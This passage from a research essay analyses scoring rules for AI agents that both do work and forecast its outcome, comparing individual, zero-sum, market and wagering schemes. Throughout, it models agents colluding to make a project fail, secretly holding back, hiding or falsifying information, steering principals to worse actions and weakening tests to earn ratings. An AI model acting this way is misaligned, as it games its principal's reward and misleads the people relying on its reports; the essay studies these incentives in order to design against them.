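Giving ten agents an incentive of 0.25 each costs at least 2.5 in total. A market scoring rule that opens at 0.50 gives each trader the same incentive and never costs more than 0.25 in total. It is cheaper because it can charge agents for bad forecasts in both directions, but this also lets a trader who lowers the price profit from failure.

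Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment when the principal's utility is uncertain or the agents can take only some actions. The overpayment matters most when the principal pays in money. A developer who uses the payments as training rewards doesn't have to fund them, and can subtract a constant from them without worrying that the model will refuse to take part.

### Selling shares in the project

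In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a related design in which a principal asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast its result, then always follows the recommendation. They ask which payments would make both the recommendation and the forecast honest.

They answer that the principal can give a single expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected utility, but nothing else about the action's possible results. The principal can't also reward the expert for honestly reporting how much the utility might vary, or how likely a particular outcome is. Such a reward would lead the expert to steer the principal toward actions whose results are easy to forecast, as the forecaster does in Othman and Sandholm's example.

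This restriction does no harm when the principal cares only whether a project succeeds, because the principal can then work out the probability of success from the expected utility. But when a project could finish early, late or never, the expert might reveal how good the result would be on average without revealing the chance that the project would never finish.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all the payment rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays, say, $1 per unit of the principal's utility. If the price rises as the expert buys, he stops when it reaches what he thinks a share is worth, which reveals his estimate. His shares also give him a reason to recommend the best action.

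The Brier score with a bonus of 1 and a fee of 1 is a rule of this kind. Together they pay 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure, as if the agent had bought 2p shares for a total of p² and each share paid 1 on success. The share price rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first two shares. An agent that expects success with probability 0.70 buys 1.4 shares at an average price of 0.35. It pays 0.49 and expects 0.98 back.

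When any of several experts might have information that changes the decision, the same restrictions apply to each one. In particular, no expert may profit if the project fails, so the principal can't let them bet against it by *short-selling* shares. In the market version of the two-agent project, the first agent short-sold shares, which lowered the price, and then held back.

Without short-selling, the principal can't pay experts according to how much they correct its beliefs, as prediction markets do. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects to earn something. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest scaling each expert's pay to what the principal would have paid in advance for that expert's information.

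### Adding a small reward for accuracy

A principal may still want an accurate forecast of every possible outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to get one for the chosen action. The forecaster predicts the results of each action, and the principal takes the action that looks best. The forecaster then receives the utility of what happened plus a proper score multiplied by a small number, Δ, where both the utility and the score run from 0 to 1.

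Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of delivering a whole program, worth 1, and otherwise delivers nothing, while plan B is certain to deliver half a program, worth 0.50. Plan A is worth 0.60 on average. On a quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecast scores 0.76 on average for A and 1 for B.

| Weight on accuracy | Forecaster's expected payment if A is chosen | If B is chosen |
|---|---|---|
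| 1 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.638 | 0.55 |

With a weight of 1, the forecaster does better by misreporting A's chances so that the principal chooses B. With a weight of 0.05, it wants the principal to choose A, and it can only lose by misreporting A's chances.

For this to work, Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, here 0.10, so the principal must know something about that difference in advance. Boeken and colleagues think this is reasonable when the choice is whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. It is less reasonable for a long list of actions, some of which may be almost equally good. This condition also lets them avoid Oesterheld and Conitzer's impossibility result, which covers rules that must work whatever the expert believes.

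If the principal overestimates the difference, the forecaster still won't steer it to an action that is worse by more than Δ, because the forecaster can never gain more than Δ from the accuracy score. For a yes-or-no result with the Brier score, no minimum difference is needed, because any weight up to 1 is equivalent to a bonus of at least 1.

#### Repeating the project

Boeken and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't reward any particular result. If the principal can observe several independent results for the same forecast, it can estimate how much of the agent's loss comes from the unpredictability of the result and subtract that amount.

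If a project is run twice, the principal can pay an agent that reports p an amount equal to p times the number of successes, minus p², and minus another 1 if both runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, the average payment is −(p − q)². The agent does best by reporting p = q, and its average payment is then zero whatever q is, so it is indifferent to q. No payment rule can achieve both when the principal sees only one result.

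The method fails if agents can treat the runs differently. In the two-agent project, the agents could both work in one run, both hold back in the other, and report 0.35. Each would then expect to earn 0.1225, whereas honest agents that did the same thing in both runs would expect to earn 0.

### One agent acts and another forecasts

When Hudson first proposed zero-sum scoring for conditional forecasts, Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two agents. One recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to how well things turn out. The other forecasts the result of that action and is scored with a proper scoring rule. The recommender has an incentive to recommend the best action. The forecaster can't change the recommendation, so it has no reason to lie. Unlike Hudson's main theorem, this scheme doesn't require the agents to have the same information.

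Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the division of roles depends on what each expert knows. Half the time, the first expert learns which action is best. The principal then follows that expert's recommendation and can safely pay the second expert a Brier score for forecasting the result. Otherwise, the principal follows the second expert's recommendation and must pay that expert with shares.

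In the two-agent project, the principal could pay the two workers only for success and ask a third agent for the forecast. Each worker's expected pay is then Bq, which rises with the probability of success, so any positive bonus makes working the better choice as long as work costs the agents nothing. The principal no longer needs a bonus of 0.30 or 0.65, because the workers no longer receive a reward for accuracy that favors not working.

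The separation works only if the forecaster can't affect the result. If people would react to the forecast, the principal may have to keep it sealed. The forecaster still prefers a predictable result, and it would gain 0.21 if the workers made failure certain instead of both working. The workers would together lose 1.40B, where B is the bonus. If the forecaster can compensate them, the principal needs a bonus above 0.15 to make this unprofitable.

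The principal loses information that only the workers have. Suppose each worker independently has a 20% chance of being unable to do its part, and only the workers find out.

| Who was able to work | How often | True chance of success | Outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| One | 32% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 4% | 0 | 0.56 |

The outside forecaster honestly reports 0.56 every time, even when the project is certain to fail. Its average Brier score is 0.7536, compared with 0.7928 for a forecaster who knew what both workers had done. The difference may matter much more to a principal who could have repaired the missing half.

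The principal could ask the workers directly, but they earn nothing for answering accurately. A worker would have a reason to admit that its half was broken if the principal would then help fix it, but a reason to hide the problem if the principal would cancel the project. To reward accurate answers, the principal has to score the workers' forecasts, which again requires a larger bonus.

### Whether the principal has to specify its values

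Hudson objected that paying the recommender would again require the principal to specify its values. If people could do that well enough, Hudson argued, they could train an AI system to pursue those values directly and wouldn't need a forecaster.

Oesterheld answered that the principal doesn't need to write down a utility function in advance. It can read the forecasts for each action, choose the action it prefers, and later rate only the outcome that occurs. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal never has to rate an outcome, but it has to compare entire probability distributions. Oesterheld thought this was much harder, since realistic forecasts would cover an enormous number of possibilities.

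Hudson's best reply was that specifying a utility function pushes the system toward a particular goal, which is a safety risk because anything bad that the function leaves out may go unnoticed. There is no such push when a person chooses an action based on what they know it might lead to.

But Oesterheld pointed out that a person can read the forecasts and choose under either method, so this can't be a reason to prefer zero-sum scoring. He also worried that judging forecasts would give agents more opportunity to deceive people. The agents would look for actions whose forecasts seemed attractive to people, who are prone to systematic errors about risk.

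Oesterheld identified one clear advantage of zero-sum scoring after discussing the question with Johannes Treutlein, Hudson's coauthor on the early proposal. Paying for the result works only if the principal wants to maximize expected utility. Zero-sum scoring also works for a principal with other consistent preferences, such as one that would reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of disaster, however good the plan was on average. Oesterheld didn't consider this very important, because he finds expected-utility maximization much more plausible than the alternatives.

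Oesterheld is right that the principal doesn't have to specify its values in advance. But the agents still try to maximize the principal's later ratings, and this is the stronger version of Hudson's objection. If the principal rates a program by whether it passes its tests, agents that can edit the tests have a reason to weaken them. Under zero-sum scoring, the agents don't gain from a good rating. The principal could still choose badly if the forecasts covered only the test results, because a plan to weaken the tests would then look best.

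## When agents can act in secret

Hudson's guarantees assume that the agents can influence the result only through their reports to the principal. When Hudson presented the design to other researchers in 2024, one reader asked about forecasters who could also act on the world. For example, if everyone expects the same candidate to win an election, one forecaster could bribe that candidate to drop out and then forecast a win for the rival. Hudson agreed that such forecasters could make their own predictions come true, but replied that by default a predictive model can only predict.

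That reply doesn't help a principal whose forecasters also do the work. The same reader had first asked whether agents might make the world harder to predict in order to hurt their competitors. Hudson answered that this would hurt every agent equally, so the effects would cancel out. But they cancel out only if all the agents know about the change, and an agent that acts in secret knows something its competitors don't.

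### Neither working nor failing is stable

Suppose the principal uses zero-sum scoring with the Brier score for the two-agent project. Each agent's expected payment is its partner's squared error minus its own. If both agents foresee everything correctly, each receives 0. The table shows what happens if one secretly acts differently.

| What the agents expect | What one agent secretly does | Partner's forecast | True chance of success | The agent's gain |
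|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Works and reports 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Both work | Holds back and reports 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Only this agent works | Holds back and reports 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1225 |

In the first row, the agent makes the project harder to predict. Its own Brier score falls from 1 to 0.7725, but its partner's falls to 0.65, and only the difference between the two scores matters. Collusion, which is an equilibrium under individual scoring, is therefore no longer one, because each agent would gain by secretly doing its job.

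The same incentive undermines an agreement to work. Repeating the project doesn't make the agreement hold. Partners usually enforce agreements by threatening to withhold future gains, but zero-sum scoring leaves no gains to withhold. The worst a partner can do is hold an agent's average payment to 0, which is what the agent was already getting.

### The only equilibrium

Since no fixed plan is stable, each agent has to be unpredictable. Suppose an agent works with probability w, and its partner knows w but not whether the agent worked.

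1. **Each agent reports its honest estimate.** It knows whether it added 0.35 to the chance of success itself, and it adds 0.35 times the probability that its partner worked.

2. **The partner's error depends on the agent's choice.** If the agent works, the partner's forecast is too low by 0.35(1 − w) on average. If it holds back, the partner's forecast is too high by 0.35w on average.

3. **The agent's own expected error doesn't.** That error comes from not knowing what its partner did, and it is equally large whether the agent works or holds back.

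4. **The agent prefers whichever choice its partner expects less.** Working instead of holding back changes its expected payment by 0.1225(1 − 2w). If w were above 1/2, the agent would always hold back, and if w were below 1/2, it would always work. Either would contradict what the partner believes, so w must be exactly 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to the partner. Each agent therefore works half the time, reporting 0.525 after working and 0.175 after holding back. Both expect a payment of 0.

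Hudson's main proof starts from the fact that an honest agent can't lose on average. This isn't true when agents can act in secret, because an agent that always works and honestly reports 0.70 can lose 0.1225 to a partner that secretly holds back. To be safe, an agent has to randomize whether it works. If it works at random half the time, its partner can't predict its choice, and the partner's forecast will on average be at least as far off as the agent's.

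*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models real markets in which a manipulator is unpredictable in a similar way. She bets on the price of an asset and then sometimes trades the asset just before the bet settles, to push the price her way. She doesn't do this every time because the more often other traders expect it, the more they discount late orders and the less she can move the price. She profits at the expense of ordinary traders, whereas the two agents here can exploit only each other and so gain nothing on average.

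The agents' opposing incentives also resemble those in Ottaviani and Sørensen's company market, where optimists help a project and pessimists hinder it. But the two agents start with the same beliefs, which diverge only because each knows what it did and its partner doesn't. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, everyone can also infer the combined effect of interference from the market price. The agents can't anticipate each other's interference this way because their forecasts are sealed.

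### What the principal learns

The project now succeeds 35% of the time on average, half as often as when both agents work. That is still better than the certain failure that agents prefer under individual scoring.

The principal also learns a great deal from the two forecasts together:

| Who worked | How often | The two forecasts | Their sum minus 0.35 | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
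| Both | 25% | 0.525 and 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One | 50% | 0.525 and 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 25% | 0.175 and 0.175 | 0 | 0 |

Although each forecast is off by 0.175, the principal can work out both hidden actions and the exact chance of success from the pair. In the collusive equilibrium, the forecasts were perfectly accurate, but a principal could learn from them only that the project would fail, and one who understood the incentives would have known that already.

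To read the forecasts this way, the principal must know how the agents arrived at them. If it averaged them, it would get 0.525 when both agents worked, which is too low, 0.35 when one did, and 0.175 when neither did, which is too high. If it believed the more favorable forecast, as Hudson's optimistic principal does, it would get 0.525 in three of the four cases and be wrong in all four.

The principal also can't freely punish agents based on what it learns. If it fined an agent for reporting 0.175, an agent that had held back could report 0.18 instead and lose almost no accuracy. A fine for every low forecast would be harder to avoid, but would give agents a reason to exaggerate.

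This information is also less useful than it seems. The principal is uncertain about who worked only because the scoring made the agents unpredictable. If both agents always worked, the principal would know without asking that the chance of success was 0.70.

### Adding a bonus for success

The principal can keep zero-sum scoring and also pay each agent a bonus, B, if the project succeeds. Working then raises an agent's expected bonus by 0.35B. The most it can gain by secretly holding back is 0.1225, when its partner is certain that it will work. Working is therefore better if

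0.35B > 0.1225, or B > 0.35.

Above this threshold, an agent does better by working whatever its partner does, as long as the partner forecasts honestly, which is always in the partner's interest. Individual scoring needed a bonus of 0.65 to rule out mutual failure, because the bonus had to outweigh the reward for making failure certain. The zero-sum bonus can be smaller because it only has to outweigh the advantage of surprising a partner, which is less than that reward.

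Smaller bonuses also raise the chance of success. With a bonus B below 0.35, each agent works with probability 1/2 + B/0.70, and the average chance of success is 0.35 + B. With a bonus of 0.14, for example, each agent works 70% of the time and the chance of success rises to 0.49. Under individual scoring, agents offered the same bonus would still prefer to fail together.

At the threshold, the principal expects to pay the two agents 0.49 in total when both work. Individual scoring with a bonus of 0.65 would cost 2.49, although the principal could recover some of that with a fixed fee.

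The payment must depend on success. Kilgour and Gerchak's original competitive rule let the organizer give each forecaster a subsidy set in advance, but a fixed subsidy wouldn't make either agent work, because both agents would receive the same amount even if they failed.

Setting the bonus somewhat above 0.35 would be sensible, since at the threshold an agent may be indifferent between working and not working. In Malenfant's experiment, when paying to help another agent didn't change their own payoff, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about 69% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 about 100% and Nemotron-3 Ultra about 3%. Once paying left them better off by 0.05, all three paid almost every time. In the two-agent project, a bonus of about 0.49 would give each agent the same 0.05 gain from working.

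The bonus brings back the problem Hudson wanted to avoid, because the principal must again define the result it wants. If success means passing the tests, the bonus rewards an agent that secretly weakens them. Without the bonus, weakening the tests would help an agent only if it surprised its partner.

### When the agents can't surprise each other

The principal may never see who worked, but it might be able to let the agents see each other's work before they forecast. For example, agents writing a program together could read each other's code. Both would then know the true chance of success and report it, so both would receive 0 from the scoring whatever they had done.

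The agents would no longer have any reason to hold back, but they would have no reason to work either. Any bonus, however small, would then be enough to make both work, because there would be no advantage of surprise to outweigh.

Letting agents see each other's actions helps only when scoring is zero-sum. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, traders collude even though their votes are public, because the market's subsidy gives them something to share. If two agents were scored individually, being able to watch each other would make it even easier for them to fail together.

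Copies of one model might be unable to surprise each other even without seeing each other's work. If each copy assumes that the other will choose as it does, each expects to forecast the outcome accurately whether both work or both hold back. Zero-sum scoring then leaves them indifferent between working and holding back, and again any bonus makes them work. But this requires the copies' choices to match, and copies that sample their answers at random can choose differently.

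### The designs compared

The table compares the main designs on the two-agent project, with the original probabilities, simultaneous choices and no cost of working. In the market, the agents forecast in turn and then choose whether to work.

| Design | What the agents do in equilibrium | Chance of success | What the forecasts reveal | What the principal must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scoring | Both hold back, which they prefer, or both work | 0 or 0.70 | The exact chance of success | Nothing about which result it wants |
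| Market scoring rule, opening at 0.50 | Both hold back | 0 | The first price reveals the plan to fail, and the last is exact | Nothing about which result it wants |
| Individual scoring of one agent, chosen before the work | Both work | 0.70 | One forecast of 0.70 | That the unscored agent works at least 13 times in 14 |
| Individual scoring with a bonus above 0.65 | Both work | 0.70 | The exact chance of success | That it wants success, and how large a bonus is enough |
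| Workers paid for success, outside forecaster | Both work | 0.70 | The chance of success, but not what only the workers know | That it wants success, and that the forecaster can't affect it |
| Zero-sum scoring | Each works half the time | 0.35 on average | Who worked and the exact chance of success | What each agent's work contributes, to interpret the forecasts |
| Zero-sum scoring with a bonus above 0.35 | Both work | 0.70 | The exact chance of success | That it wants success, and how large a bonus is enough |

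Of the designs in the table, only zero-sum scoring without a bonus produces forecasts that vary from one project to the next. Under the others, a principal that knew the equilibrium could write down the forecasts in advance, unless the agents learned something during the work that the principal didn't know, such as that one of them couldn't do its part.

### Which results depend on the numbers

Zero-sum scoring with any strictly proper rule makes an agreed plan unstable whenever an agent can secretly change the chance of success, because that agent can then forecast accurately while its partner can't.

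In this example, each agent works exactly half the time because its work adds 0.35 to the probability of success whether or not its partner works. If a lone worker would instead succeed with probability b, each agent would work with probability b/0.70.

| Chance of success with one worker | How often each agent works | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0 |
| 0.10 | 14% | 0.04 |
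| 0.35 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.56 |

In the first row, the program needs both halves to run. Mutual failure is then the only equilibrium, even under zero-sum scoring, because an agent that secretly works alone doesn't change the result and so can't make its partner's forecast wrong.

This version also reverses the comparison of bonuses. If both agents are working, one of them can secretly turn a 0.70 chance of success into certain failure and gain 0.49 from its partner's error. The bonus must therefore be at least 0.70 to keep both agents working, compared with 0.30 under individual scoring. As under individual scoring, no bonus can rule out mutual failure.

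Zero-sum scoring compares much better with individual scoring when many agents each contribute a little. Suppose ten agents each add 0.07 to the chance of success, whatever the others do. Without a bonus, each still works half the time. A bonus above 0.07 per agent makes them all work, because an agent that secretly holds back can make the others' forecasts wrong by only 0.07. Under individual scoring, each agent would need a bonus above 0.93 to start working while the others held back.

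Finally, the effort of working may subtract from an agent's payoff. Under zero-sum scoring without a bonus, subtracting 0.049 would lower the probability that each agent works from 50% to 30%, and the average chance of success from 35% to 21%. If the effort subtracted 0.1225 or more, neither agent would work, because the gain from surprising its partner would no longer exceed that amount.

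## What each design costs in information

A principal usually asks several agents for forecasts because they know different things. Hudson's theorems assume that every agent knows the true probabilities, and Hudson names relaxing this assumption as one of two main directions for further work. Without this assumption, zero-sum scoring no longer removes the agents' interest in a predictable result.

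### When one agent knows more

Differences in knowledge between two agents don't make them less honest if neither can influence the event. These differences become a problem when the better-informed agent can influence the event or the principal's choice.

If its rival knows nothing and always reports 0.50, an informed agent expects to earn (q − 0.5)², which is 0.04 when success has probability 0.70 and 0.25 when the result is certain. The agent would earn the same in a market that opened at 0.50, but there the principal would pay instead of the rival.

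In the two-agent project, if one agent works but always reports 0.50, the other expects to earn 0.04 by working and 0.0225 by holding back, so it works. But if the program needs both halves to run, holding back guarantees failure and earns 0.25, so it holds back.

An agent can gain by misreporting even if its rival is ignorant about only one action. Hudson's early proposal describes two agents that predict how a user will rate films, one of which always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. To put numbers on this, suppose the user has a 40% chance of liking *Pulp Fiction* and a 60% chance of liking another film. Both agents know the 60% figure, but one is sure that the user would hate *Pulp Fiction*. If the better-informed agent falsely reports 61% for *Pulp Fiction*, a user who believes the more favorable forecast will watch it. That agent is then off by 21 points and its rival by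 40, so it gains about 0.116 by steering the user to the worse film.

Hudson hopes that equally capable models will have beliefs similar enough to make such opportunities rare, but doesn't expect this to hold for very powerful models.

### What the principal's choice reveals

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that together would make agents with private information report honestly, and came to doubt that such a pair exists. The principal scores only the forecasts for the action it takes, and its choice depends partly on what the other agents reported. For each action, an agent therefore does best by reporting what it would believe if it learned that the principal had chosen that action.

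For example, suppose plan A has a known 55% chance of success. Plan B is equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of success, or bad, with a 20% chance. Two agents each run their own test of whether B is good, and each test is right 75% of the time. An agent should put B's chance of success at 65% if its test favors B and at 35% if its test goes against B. The chance is 74% if both tests favor B and 50% if they conflict.

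If the principal believes the more favorable forecast, it takes B whenever either agent reports more than 55%. An agent with an unfavorable test knows that the principal will take B only if its partner's test was favorable, which makes the true chance 50%. If both report honestly, each is off by 15 points and earns nothing. If the agent with the unfavorable test reports 50% instead of 35%, it earns 0.0225 in those cases.

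The way the principal combines the forecasts also affects its decisions, even when the agents are honest:

| How the principal decides | Chance of success with honest forecasts |
|---|---|
| Always takes A | 0.550 |
| Believes the more favorable forecast for B | 0.591 |
| Believes one agent, drawn at random | 0.600 |
| Averages the forecasts for B | 0.609 |

Averaging does as well here as knowing both test results. But the agents would still gain by reporting 50% after an unfavorable test, and this would raise the average to 57.5% when the tests conflict. The principal would then take B when A was better, and the chance of success would fall to 0.591.

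#### Repeated public forecasts

Hudson conjectures that agents could still pool their knowledge by repeatedly publishing forecasts. If they start with the same beliefs and then receive private signals, some scoring rule and decision rule should make their forecasts converge to what they would believe if each of them knew every signal. The conjecture is analogous to Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational people with the same starting beliefs can't disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge. But Hudson couldn't rule out that an agent would mislead the others in early rounds and profit from their mistakes later.

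Even honest agents can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two agents each write half of a program and pick one of two data formats at random, and the program works only if the formats match. Each agent knows only its own choice, so it reports a 50% chance that the program will work. Neither learns anything from the other's report, so both repeat 50% in every round, even though they could work out the result by combining what they know. With honest agents, the conjecture therefore fails for events like this one.

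Economists call a bet *separable* if traders can't get stuck in this way. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) cites a 2012 result that markets pool the traders' information if and only if the bet is separable, whether the traders are short-sighted or strategic.

Language models also have trouble with less extreme cases. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave models private signals and had them trade in prediction markets. The median market pooled the signals well in easy cases but did worse when traders had to reason more than two levels deep about what others knew. Letting the models talk to each other didn't make the markets more accurate.

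### Scoring copies of one model

To fix this, Hudson proposes scoring copies of the same model against each other. If the copies also receive the same information, neither has an advantage, and their shared interest in a predictable result cancels out again.

This requires each copy to treat the other's report as fixed, even though the other copy will report the same thing. Hudson notes that an agent would do this if it followed *causal decision theory*, which evaluates a choice only by what the choice causes, but that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons this way. If a copy instead expects its twin to match whatever it reports, it expects a payment of 0 from every forecast and has no reason to be honest. (The next section covers how models reason about their copies.)

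The repair also removes the usual reason for asking several agents, because two copies with the same information give the principal the same forecast twice. The principal could preserve some variety by using several pairs with different information. One reader of Hudson's work suggested something similar for a theoretical kind of prediction market, in which each trader would have a duplicate with the same knowledge and compete only against it. For a program, two copies could read the test logs while two others read the code. Neither pair would have a stake in how predictable the result was, but the principal would need twice as many agents and would have to combine the pairs' forecasts itself. If it used those forecasts to choose an action, each pair could still infer something about the other's forecast from that choice.

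Hudson's experiment approximated differences in information by using *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a neural network, to get two different forecasts from one model. Training these forecasts against each other worked about as well as training against an identical copy. But the differences were random, so neither forecast had a lasting advantage the model could learn to exploit, whereas an agent with private information may know exactly where its rival is wrong.

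### Paying agents to learn

Agents may also have to do some work before they know anything useful. Suppose the probability of success is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and an agent can find out which through effort equivalent to losing k points of Brier score. Without finding out, it reports 0.50 and expects a score of 0.75. Finding out raises the expected score to 0.84, so the effort is worthwhile when k is below 0.09.

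Zero-sum scoring gives the same incentive, because what an agent learns doesn't change its rival's score. After subtracting the cost of learning, the agent expects:

| | Rival learns | Rival doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns | −k | 0.09 − k |
| Agent doesn't learn | −0.09 | 0 |

An agent gains 0.09 − k by learning, whatever its rival does, so both learn and end up worse off than if neither had. If they can refuse the job, the principal must pay each a flat fee of at least k.

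Individual scoring can be as cheap as zero-sum scoring, since the principal could charge each agent a fixed 0.84 − k to take part. But to set that charge, the principal must know in advance how predictable the event will be, whereas the flat fee under zero-sum scoring depends only on the cost of learning. Under either rule, the principal pays at least 2k in total for two agents to learn the same fact.

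The two rules differ more if the agents can make a joint plan. If both learn, together they gain 0.18 − 2k under individual scoring but lose 2k under zero-sum scoring, so under the zero-sum rule they would rather agree to stay ignorant and both report 0.50. Copies that expect each other's choices to match would also stay ignorant under that rule, even without an agreement, because learning would leave each of them worse off by k.

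#### Keeping secrets

Under individual scoring, an agent that has learned the true probability can tell its partner without lowering its own score. Under zero-sum scoring, telling an uninformed partner lowers its score by 0.09. If it deceived its partner into believing the chance was 0.2 when it was really 0.8, it would score even higher than by staying silent, at 0.36. The partner therefore has good reason to ignore anything the agent says.

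The loss can be much larger when agents hold different pieces of the answer. In the example of the two data formats, sharing would raise both agents' expected scores from 0.75 to 1 under individual scoring. Under zero-sum scoring, an agent that revealed its format without learning its partner's would lose 0.25, so both stay silent. The principal then gets two 50% forecasts for a result the agents could have worked out together.

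Secrecy can also harm the project. Suppose both agents intend to work, but one discovers that it can't do its part. If it hides this, it gains 0.1225, the same as it would by secretly holding back. The principal can learn of the problem from the forecast, but the partner, who might have been able to help, doesn't find out.

Conitzer's pooled forecast would remove the reason for secrecy but restore the agents' common interest in a predictable result.

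### Wagering among language models

When agents know different things, the principal also has to decide whose forecasts to trust. In a *wagering mechanism*, each agent submits a forecast and a stake. The mechanism pays each agent according to how that agent's score compares with the others', and gives more weight to forecasts with larger stakes when it combines them.

The standard version pays each agent its stake times the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average of all agents' scores, including its own. The payments sum to zero, and with equal stakes they are a scaled-down version of zero-sum scoring. But Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that this version's guarantee of honesty assumes agents wouldn't change their beliefs after seeing the others' reports.

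An agent's own score counts for more when the others stake more, and their stakes may depend on what they know. Suppose one agent thinks success has a 50% chance and always stakes 1. Its partner knows the result and stakes 3 before a success but only 1 before a failure. The first agent's score then has a weight of 3/4 after a success and 1/2 after a failure, so its best report is 60% instead of the 50% it believes. A similar problem arises when the principal chooses between actions, because that choice also depends on what others know.

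Luo and colleagues solve it by comparing each agent only with the others and adding a charge for large stakes. An agent that stakes w receives

w(s − b − cw),

where s is its own score, b is a benchmark based on the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and c sets the size of the charge. The agent can't influence b, so honest forecasting is best whatever the others do. Its best stake is its expected advantage over b divided by 2c, or zero if it expects no advantage.

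The payments no longer balance exactly, but the principal can lose only a limited amount. In the experiments, c was 1/2 and the principal could lose at most 0.5, however many agents took part. An agent that expected to beat the benchmark by 0.09 would stake 0.09 and expect to earn about 0.004.

#### Finding the agent that knows

Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to choose its stakes. In one test, they asked copies of a medical model questions about research findings and gave the relevant abstract to one copy, chosen at random. On its own, the model was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it. With eight copies, weighting the forecasts equally gave 67.2% accuracy, while weighting them by stake gave 87.1%.

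In another test, one copy of a different model received evidence that often made the correct forecast less certain. The table shows how far the combined forecast was from the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Number of copies | Equal weights | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 38.9 | 44.6 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 24.0 |

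Weighting by confidence did worst because the copies without evidence were often more confident. The informed copy always had the largest stake, but the small stakes of the others added up as the group grew.

In all of these private-information tests, a single model had all the useful evidence, so the mechanism only had to identify that model. Combining separate pieces of evidence is harder. No choice of stakes would help with the two data formats, because any weighted average of two 50% forecasts is still 50%.

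The models also had no influence on the outcomes. If they had, this payment rule could have encouraged them to manipulate the outcomes, because the expected payment grows with the square of an agent's advantage. Against a benchmark forecast of 0.50, an informed agent would expect a payment of 0.0008 when success has probability 0.70 and 0.031 when the result is certain, about 39 times as much. Under zero-sum scoring, the ratio is only about six.

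#### Accuracy and contribution

Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, keep the payments exactly balanced through what amounts to zero-sum scoring with a flat fee. A client pays a fixed sum for each forecasting session, and the forecasters split it equally, with adjustments for each one's accuracy relative to the others.

According to a 2008 proof, only this form of payment rewards honest reporting, pays out exactly what it takes in, treats all forecasters alike and never pays one forecaster more because another has improved. It rewards accuracy even when a forecaster adds nothing the others lack. Vitali and Pinson tested it with nine forecasts of Belgian offshore wind power. One forecaster had a large weight in the combined forecast but ranked eighth in total pay. The highest and lowest monthly payments differed by only 1–3%, which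 left little incentive to improve.

Random payments can satisfy some requirements that fixed formulas can't. A fixed formula that rewards honest forecasts, never loses money and never makes a forecaster expect a loss can still leave forecasters with profitable side bets to make with each other. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) presents randomized versions that leave no such bets.

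### Leaving agents out

Other designs avoid some of these problems by using fewer forecasts from the people or systems that know most. We can compare how much information these designs lose using the version of the two-agent project in which each worker has a 20% chance of being unable to do its part. We assume that each worker learns only about its own half and works whenever it can.

| Whose private knowledge the principal gets | Average Brier score of its best forecast |
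|---|---|
| Both workers' | 0.7928 |
| One worker's | 0.7732 |
| Neither worker's | 0.7536 |

Scoring only one worker, chosen at random before the work, loses half of the available improvement. The scored worker also no longer does its part, because it would need to be more than 93% sure that its partner will work, and its partner is able to work only 80% of the time. A success bonus above 0.09 would fix this. If the principal instead chose whom to score after the work, it could collect honest forecasts from both workers, but both would again prefer to fail together.

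Leaving agents out loses less information when their knowledge overlaps. In Vitali and Pinson's wind-power test, randomly removing a quarter of the forecasts raised the combined forecast's error by no more than 3%, and removing half raised it by 3–7%. Removing three quarters made the combined forecast less accurate than the best single forecaster's.

Choosing actions at random keeps all the forecasts, but the principal sometimes has to take a worse action. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 25%, taking B in 5% of cases lowers the average chance of success by 1.25 percentage points. Choosing one agent at random to believe means ignoring what the others know. In the example with two tests of plan B, this lowered the chance of success from 0.609 to 0.600 with honest forecasts.

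Relying on an outside forecaster loses both workers' private knowledge, unless the outsider can inspect their work. The loss would be small for a program whose tests the outsider can run, but larger for work whose faults only the workers can see.

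## Whether real agents find these equilibria

Whether agents would reach these equilibria is a separate question from whether they exist. Two agents might not notice that a failed project gives them a higher reward, or they might notice and do the work anyway. Several recent studies test parts of this question with human traders, trained forecasters, pricing algorithms and language models. None scores agents on forecasts of a result they produce together, so the studies apply to the two-agent project only by analogy.

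### People who can move the result

In February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays according to whether Bitcoin's price goes up or down over five minutes. A trader can bet on a rise and then buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up. Dai and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 16,000 of the contracts.

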